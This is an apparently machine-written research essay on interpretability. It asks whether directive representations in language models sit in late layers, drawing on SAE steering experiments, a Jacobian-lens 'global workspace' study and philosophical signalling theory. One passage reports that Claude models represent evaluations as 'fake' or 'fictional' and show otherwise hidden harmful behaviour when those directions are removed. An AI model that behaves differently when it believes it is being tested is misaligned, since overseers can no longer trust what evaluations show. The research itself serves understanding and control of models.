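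In one test, they tried to stop the model from writing about scientific concepts after an opening about theoretical physics. They started with ten features, nine of them from layers 18 to 24, and used the chains to find related features elsewhere. To suppress a feature, they multiplied its contribution to the residual stream by a factor r. An r of 0 removes the feature, and an r of −4 turns an activation of 5 into −20. GPT-4o mini rated how much the text was about science and how coherent it was.

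When Laptev and colleagues suppressed features at one layer at a time, the best layer moved earlier as the suppression became stronger. They suggest that later layers can restore fluent language after an early intervention. Suppressing features at all layers up to a given point worked better than suppressing them at one layer, perhaps because many small changes disturb the residual stream less than one large change.

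Laptev and colleagues also tried to make the model write about research methods. The ten features they started from were all in layers 12 to 25, but the best result came from related features at layer 5, only 19% of the way through the model. This is a rare test of steering in the region where Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero. The test was very small, covering only one theme, and Laptev and colleagues say they did not tune the steering strengths properly. The prompt was the same opening about theoretical physics, which a model might follow with a discussion of research methods even without steering. The number of features also differed between layers, so the total steering may have been stronger at layer 5.

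The best layer may depend on the task. *Where to Steer* (2026), which uses steering vectors instead of SAE features, presents a method that chooses a layer for each input. Its fixed-layer baselines use the best layer for each behaviour, found by testing every layer of Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 14B. A similar sweep with SAE features, with steering strength scaled to the size of the residual stream at each layer, would show more directly whether late features steer better.

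## What the pattern implies about where directive representations sit

Some of a language model's internal representations describe its input, and others direct what it does next. Locating the directive ones would help people predict or change the model's behaviour. Output scores rise with depth, which suggests looking in late layers, but a high output score doesn't by itself show that a feature has directive content. Philosophers have developed criteria for distinguishing describing from directing in much simpler signalling systems, and these criteria help to check what the layer scores imply.

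### Signals that inform and signals that instruct

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both players benefit if the act suits the state. In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville illustrate the game with a story from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church would hang one lantern in the steeple if the British army came by land and two if it came by sea, and Paul Revere would ride out with the matching warning.

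One lantern could mean "the British are coming by land" or "give the land warning", and nothing in the game favours either reading. Franke's *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes the meanings that evolve in such games as apparent hybrids of assertion and directive. Lewis had noticed this too, and according to Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007), he separated signals that inform from signals that instruct by who has to deliberate. A signal informs if the sender only reports and the receiver must work out what to do, and it instructs if the sender works that out and the receiver just does it.

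Huttegger counts as deliberation any mechanism that processes information and eventually produces an output, so the criterion does not require conscious thought. Vervet monkeys usually run up a tree as soon as they hear a leopard alarm, which makes that call look like an instruction. After a snake alarm, they stand up and look around before deciding what to do, so that call looks more like information. Huttegger treats the difference as a matter of degree.

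Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, instead classifies representations by what they are for. A descriptive representation must match the facts for its consumer, meaning whatever uses it, to do its job properly. The consumer of a directive representation has the job of making the world match it. Millikan argues that the most basic representations, which she calls pushmi-pullyu representations, are both at once. In her account, purely descriptive and purely directive representations are useful only to a system that can combine them, because action requires both facts and a goal.

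Zollman (2011) proposed an information-based criterion for whether a signal informs or instructs. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) explains it with a game in which two receivers must do different things. Suppose that in state 1 the first receiver should go left and the second right, and in state 2 the reverse. The sender can send both receivers the same signal for the state and let each work out its own move, or it can send "left" to one and "right" to the other. In the first code, a signal identifies the state but, averaged over the two receivers, leads to "left" as often as to "right", so by Zollman's criterion it informs. In the second, a signal identifies the act but occurs equally often in both states, so it instructs.

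In Chen's own game, the receiver can observe something that the sender cannot. An imperative message is enough to determine the right act, while an indicative one determines it only when combined with the receiver's observation. Both kinds of message can identify the same state of affairs equally well, so they differ only in how they lead to acts.

In a language model, earlier layers act as the sender, a feature's direction in the residual stream is the signal, and later layers and the output matrix are the receivers. Zollman's and Chen's criteria suit this case well because many blocks read the same stream, and each combines a feature's direction with the stream's other contents.

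### Why information about acts needs an intervention

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities. There are two kinds, one about the state that the sender observed and one about the act that the receiver will take. For a particular state and a particular act, they are

information about the state = log₂ [p(state | signal) / p(state)]

information about the act = log₂ [p(act | signal) / p(act)]

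If the British are equally likely to come by land or by sea, seeing one lantern raises the probability of land from 0.5 to 1. The ratio is 2, so the lantern carries 1 bit about the state and, by the same calculation, 1 bit about Revere's warning. Skyrms measures a signal's information about all the states together by averaging the information about each state, weighted by that state's probability given the signal, which gives a KL divergence.

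Calcott and colleagues argue that the second formula does not capture whether a channel affects behavior. They describe an organism that responds to a cue in its environment through an internal channel. The cue is present 20% of the time, and the channel carries 0.72 bits on average about what the organism does. They then add a second channel that copies the first. It also carries 0.72 bits about the act, although changing it would not affect what the organism does.

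They solve this by replacing the observed probability with p(act | do(signal)), the probability of the act when an experimenter sets the signal. The first channel still scores 0.72 bits, but the copy now scores zero. The state side needs no such change because a channel only has to correlate with a state to represent it.

This correction matters a great deal for language models because text is predictable. A feature that is active on "et" will often precede "al", even if the model doesn't use it to predict "al". Any feature that tracks the context will carry some information about the next token. A late feature could even record a decision that other directions in the stream caused. Calcott and colleagues mention a biological parallel, in which animals send a copy of their movement commands to their sensory systems and use it to tell whether they bumped into something or something bumped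 into them.

The result also depends on which values the experimenter sets. Calcott and colleagues distinguish actual control from potential control. To measure actual control, the experimenter sets the signal to each value as often as it naturally occurs; to measure potential control, the experimenter makes all its values equally likely. Ablation is closer to a test of actual control, while the output score uses very strong amplification, which pushes the signal beyond the values used in either measure.

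Another of their examples shows how a channel with a backup can look useless under ablation and powerful under steering. Two channels carry the same cue to a receiver that acts if either is on. When both are on, switching one off changes nothing, so an ablation would suggest it has no influence. When both are off, switching one on triggers the act. If the cue is present half the time, Calcott and colleagues' measure gives each channel half a bit.

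### Two invented features

Suppose feature A is active mostly in one kind of context, such as text about tax law. This context has a base rate of 0.01 and a probability of 0.8 when the feature is active. Amplifying the feature raises the probability of one output token from 0.01 to 0.02. Feature B's context has the same base rate but a probability of only 0.02 when the feature is active, and amplifying feature B raises the probability of one output token from 0.01 to 0.8.

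| Feature | Input context | Information about context | Output token | Information about token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 → 0.8 | 6.3 bits | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1 bit |
| B | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1 bit | 0.01 → 0.8 | 6.3 bits |

The context figures come from observing when the feature is active, and the token figures come from intervening on it. By these measures, A is mostly descriptive and B is mostly directive.

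How lopsided they are depends on the version of the measure. The table counts only one context and one token. If the context is simply present or absent, Skyrms's average for the larger change is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.99) ≈ 4.6 bits

For the smaller change it is about 0.006 bits. A ratio of about six to one becomes about 800 to one, so a writer who calls a feature "mostly" descriptive needs to specify the measure.

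The output score can also rank features differently, because it subtracts probabilities where Skyrms divides them. B would have an output score of about 0.79 if this token were its highest-ranked lens token. A feature that raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand would give it 10 bits, more than B gives, but would have an output score of only about 0.001. Bits measure the increase relative to the token's earlier probability, so a feature can give many bits to a token the model is still unlikely to write, but its output score will then be low.

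The output score and Skyrms's average also differ on suppression. If a feature lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.01, the output score doesn't count the drop, but Skyrms's average is about 2.2 bits. Counting suppression seems right for a measure of direction, since stopping an act is also a way to control it.

### From layers to directive content

The argument from depth is strongest in Gemma-2, where, judging by input and output scores, features appear mostly input-aligned in early layers and mostly output-aligned in late ones. On this argument, anyone looking for directive representations should search late layers and choose candidates by their effects on the model's output.

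Researchers have drawn parts of this conclusion. Arad and colleagues recommend choosing features by output score, at least for steering. Cho and colleagues conclude that late features affect the output directly, while early ones work through the layers in between. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) goes further and divides Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 into "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" layers, where the motor layers come last and drive the next word. None of these researchers claims that directive representations in general sit late. That claim requires a further step, from control over the next token to directive content, and there are several reasons to doubt that step.

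### Features with both roles

Every feature has something that activates it, and later computations can respond to any direction in the residual stream, so a feature need not be purely descriptive or purely directive. This alone does not defeat the argument, because Huttegger's distinction and Skyrms's measure both allow for degrees. If late features were mostly like B, that would be reason enough to start searching for directive representations in the late layers.

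A more serious problem is that late features do not look like B on the input side. At layer 24 of Gemma-2 2B, DAFI's descriptions correctly predicted activation for 94% of the sentences that should activate a feature, and inactivity for 94% of closely related ones. If the feature were also active on 6% of all other text, which is probably too pessimistic, a context with a base rate of 0.01 would have a probability of about 0.14 when the feature was active, a gain of 3.8 bits. So a low input score does not mean that a late feature carries little information about its context.

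A typical late feature may therefore combine A's information about its context with B's control over a token, as the "hair" feature probably does. This resembles Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representation, a single state that both registers a situation and triggers the response to it, without a separate goal.

Early features fit her account of pure description better, since later layers combine them with much else before the model produces any output. So features seem to describe the input at every depth, and late features also directly control particular words. The argument from depth can still hold with this change, but a clear input description no longer counts as a sign that a feature is not directive.

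### Next tokens and goals

A feature that makes "hair" the next word has little in common with an aim such as refusing a request or finishing a proof. One reply is that directive content does not require aims. Skyrms applies the signalling framework to bacteria, and in that framework an act is what the receiver does. A defender of the argument could add that a model's goals must affect the tokens it writes, so they must eventually act through its late layers.

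But the place where a goal takes effect need not be the place where the model holds it. A goal should also last while the model writes many different words, and the workspace study offers a way to look for such lasting content. Its method, the Jacobian lens, modifies the logit lens by including an average of what later layers do. For each layer, the researchers compute

M = average of (change in the final stream at position t′) / (change in this layer's stream at position t)

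scores = W_unembedᵀ LN(M h)

Here h is the stream vector at the layer, and t′ is position t or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts and many pairs of positions. If M were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a token can score highly when the model is disposed to write it later, even if it is not the next word.

With this lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds little readable content in roughly the first third of the model. From about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, the top lens token tends to stay the same from one position to the next, which suggests that the content lasts longer than a single word. In the last few layers, this persistence falls back towards chance and the lens tokens increasingly match the model's next token.

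In one example, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top lens token was "orange" over a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes ranked near the top. In the final layers, the top token became "edly", the rest of the word. Someone who looked only at those layers would have missed the instruction, which was still present in the middle of the model.

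In another task, the researchers found that the model needed the lens directions of earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but needed those of late layers instead to name it. Avoiding a topic is more like a goal than producing a word is, and the result places it in earlier layers. Khan and colleagues' refusal experiments also suggest this ordering, since more features failed to increase refusals at the later layer of each Gemma-2 model.

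However, the Jacobian lens may fail in early layers, and the researchers acknowledge that part of the workspace could lie there undetected. Their results are therefore better evidence that goal-like content exists before the final layers than that it begins at 38% depth.

### Early features that act through later layers

Early features also influence what a model does, as the ablations at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B and the steering from layer 5 of Gemma-2 suggested. Calcott and colleagues' measure counts influence along any causal path, not only a direct route to the output matrix, so by that measure these features would carry information about acts too.

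The best reply is that an accurate description also influences behaviour when something uses it. If amplifying the "primary" feature makes the model write "school" in one context and "colour" in another, the feature is descriptive by Chen's criterion, because its effect depends on what else the model has read. A feature that made the model write "hair" in every context would be directive.

The workspace study gives an example of such a description, although in intermediate layers. The researchers took prompts about France that asked for its capital, main language or continent, and swapped the model's "France" direction for the one for "China". They measured how much of the stream lay along each direction and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest of the stream unchanged. If the amounts were 5 for France and 0.5 for China, they would become 0.5 and 5.

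After the same swap, the model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. In Zollman's terms, the "France" direction is like a signal that identifies the state, from which each receiver works out its own act.

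A second experiment shows that even directions found by their effect on output can act as information that the model reports when asked. The researchers added the "lightning" direction to the stream while the model was reading a user's message. By definition, this direction tends to make the model say "lightning". The model did not start to write about lightning, but when it later had to say whether it had detected an injected thought, it reported lightning.

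Descriptions can still strongly affect what a model does. The study also found that Claude models sometimes represent an evaluation with words such as "fake" and "fictional", and that removing these directions could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not otherwise shown. In these cases, the description "this is fictional" seems to have helped determine what the model did, so someone who wants to control a model may need to find its descriptions as well as its directives.

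If early SAE features are mostly descriptive, their effects should vary more across contexts than those of late features, even after adjusting for the size of the effects. Researchers could test this by amplifying each feature in many contexts and measuring how much its effect varies. A feature that reliably led to the same word through later layers would count as directive, whichever layer it was in.

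### Plans and strategies in the middle layers

The middle layers of Gemma-2, where input and output scores are both low, might still hold directives that a list of 20 tokens cannot capture. Features that act on attention are one possibility.

The output score can also be low for a directive whose effect is spread over many words. Suppose that 50 words could open a refusal and each has a probability of 0.008, so that the model refuses 40% of the time. A feature that doubles all 50 probabilities raises the refusal rate to 80%. But each word gains only 0.008, so the feature's output score in this context would be below 0.01, even if all its lens tokens were among the 50.

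*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports clearer examples of directive content in intermediate layers. In one, the model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line is "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the Jacobian lens already shows "fight", and the model's line ends in "coming fight". When the researchers swapped the "fight" direction for the "light" direction, the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the model used the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

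This is a single couplet, and the study does not give the layers at which this plan appears. But there is a reason to call the representation of "fight" directive that does not apply to "France". The model has not read the word "fight", and the representation's function seems to be to produce a line that ends with it. Its direction might still have a low output score, because the planned word is several tokens away.

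In another experiment, the researchers showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. They told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, asked it to consider repeating or switching its choice, and had it answer with a single letter. Between 38% and 79% relative depth, the lens tokens were words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the strategies between the two prompts reversed both answers, so the happy prompt produced B and the sad one A.

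The "switch" direction is a problem for the reply about early features. If the last choice had been B, switching would presumably have led to A, so the token the model writes depends on the context. Chen's criterion would therefore class "switch" as a description if the acts were tokens. If the acts are repeating and switching, the direction determines which one the model performs, so it counts as a directive. Goals usually require different words in different situations, so a test that requires the same token every time excludes most goals and will tend to find directives in late layers.

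The word that names the "switch" representation also differs from the word it leads to, since the model answers "A" or "B" in this task and never writes "switch". If an SAE feature with this direction had "switch" and "change" among its lens tokens, its generation success here would be zero, even though it controlled the answer.

Both examples still involve directions that a single word can name, because the Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Evidence for directives that no token expresses has to come from behaviour that these directions don't explain. When the model was asked to continue passages with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared among the lens tokens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was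 asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65.

So something determines where the model ends a line, and it does not seem to be in the form of a number word. Similarly, after a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer about which language the passage was in, but the model continued the text in Spanish. Neither experiment shows whether the representations that control line endings and the language of the continuation are in early, middle or late layers.

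These results do not show that the low-scoring features in Gemma-2 are plans or strategies. The workspace study used much larger models, and only a small fraction of the SAE features it examined had decoder directions aligned with the Jacobian lens directions. The rest were mainly features for syntax and bookkeeping. Some of those may control things like line breaks, but many middle-layer features may not be goals or directives of any kind.

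A directive might also have no feature of its own. In Chen's game, each message has two parts. In a third of the perfect codes he considers, each part stands for one aspect of the world. In the other two thirds, at least one part has no fixed meaning, so the receiver has to use the combination. When simulated players learned one of these codes, they learned the first kind about a third of the time. If a model's middle layers use such combinations, testing features one at a time could miss a directive that several features represent together.

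The advice to search by effects is better supported than the advice to search in late layers. The Jacobian lens finds directions through their average effect on present and future outputs, and swapping those directions revealed the roles of "fight" and "switch". With SAEs, this would mean steering with middle-layer features and checking for changes in a planned rhyme, a choice between strategies or a whole reply, whether or not any lens token appears in the text.
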